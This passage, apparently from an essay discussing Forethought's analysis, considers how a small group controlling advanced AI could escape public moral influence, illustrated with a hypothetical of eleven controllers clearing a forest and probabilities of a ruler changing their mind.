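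Once a few people controlled advanced AI, widespread moral agreement could influence them mainly through their consciences, or through limits that someone had built in earlier. Agreement would also be harder to interpret. If the controllers had designed most of the population to approve of them, nearly everyone might agree that the clearing was right, but that wouldn't be evidence that the public had influenced anything.

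A long-lived ruler would at least have many chances to change their mind. A ruler with a 1% chance each year of adopting the public's view would have a 63% chance of doing so within a century. But Forethought doubts that dictators would reflect much, because they needn't justify themselves to anyone or hear opposing views. If that cut the yearly chance to 0.1%, the chance over a century would be about 10%. The eleven could clear the forest in a few years, so even a ruler who changed their mind would probably do so too late to save it.
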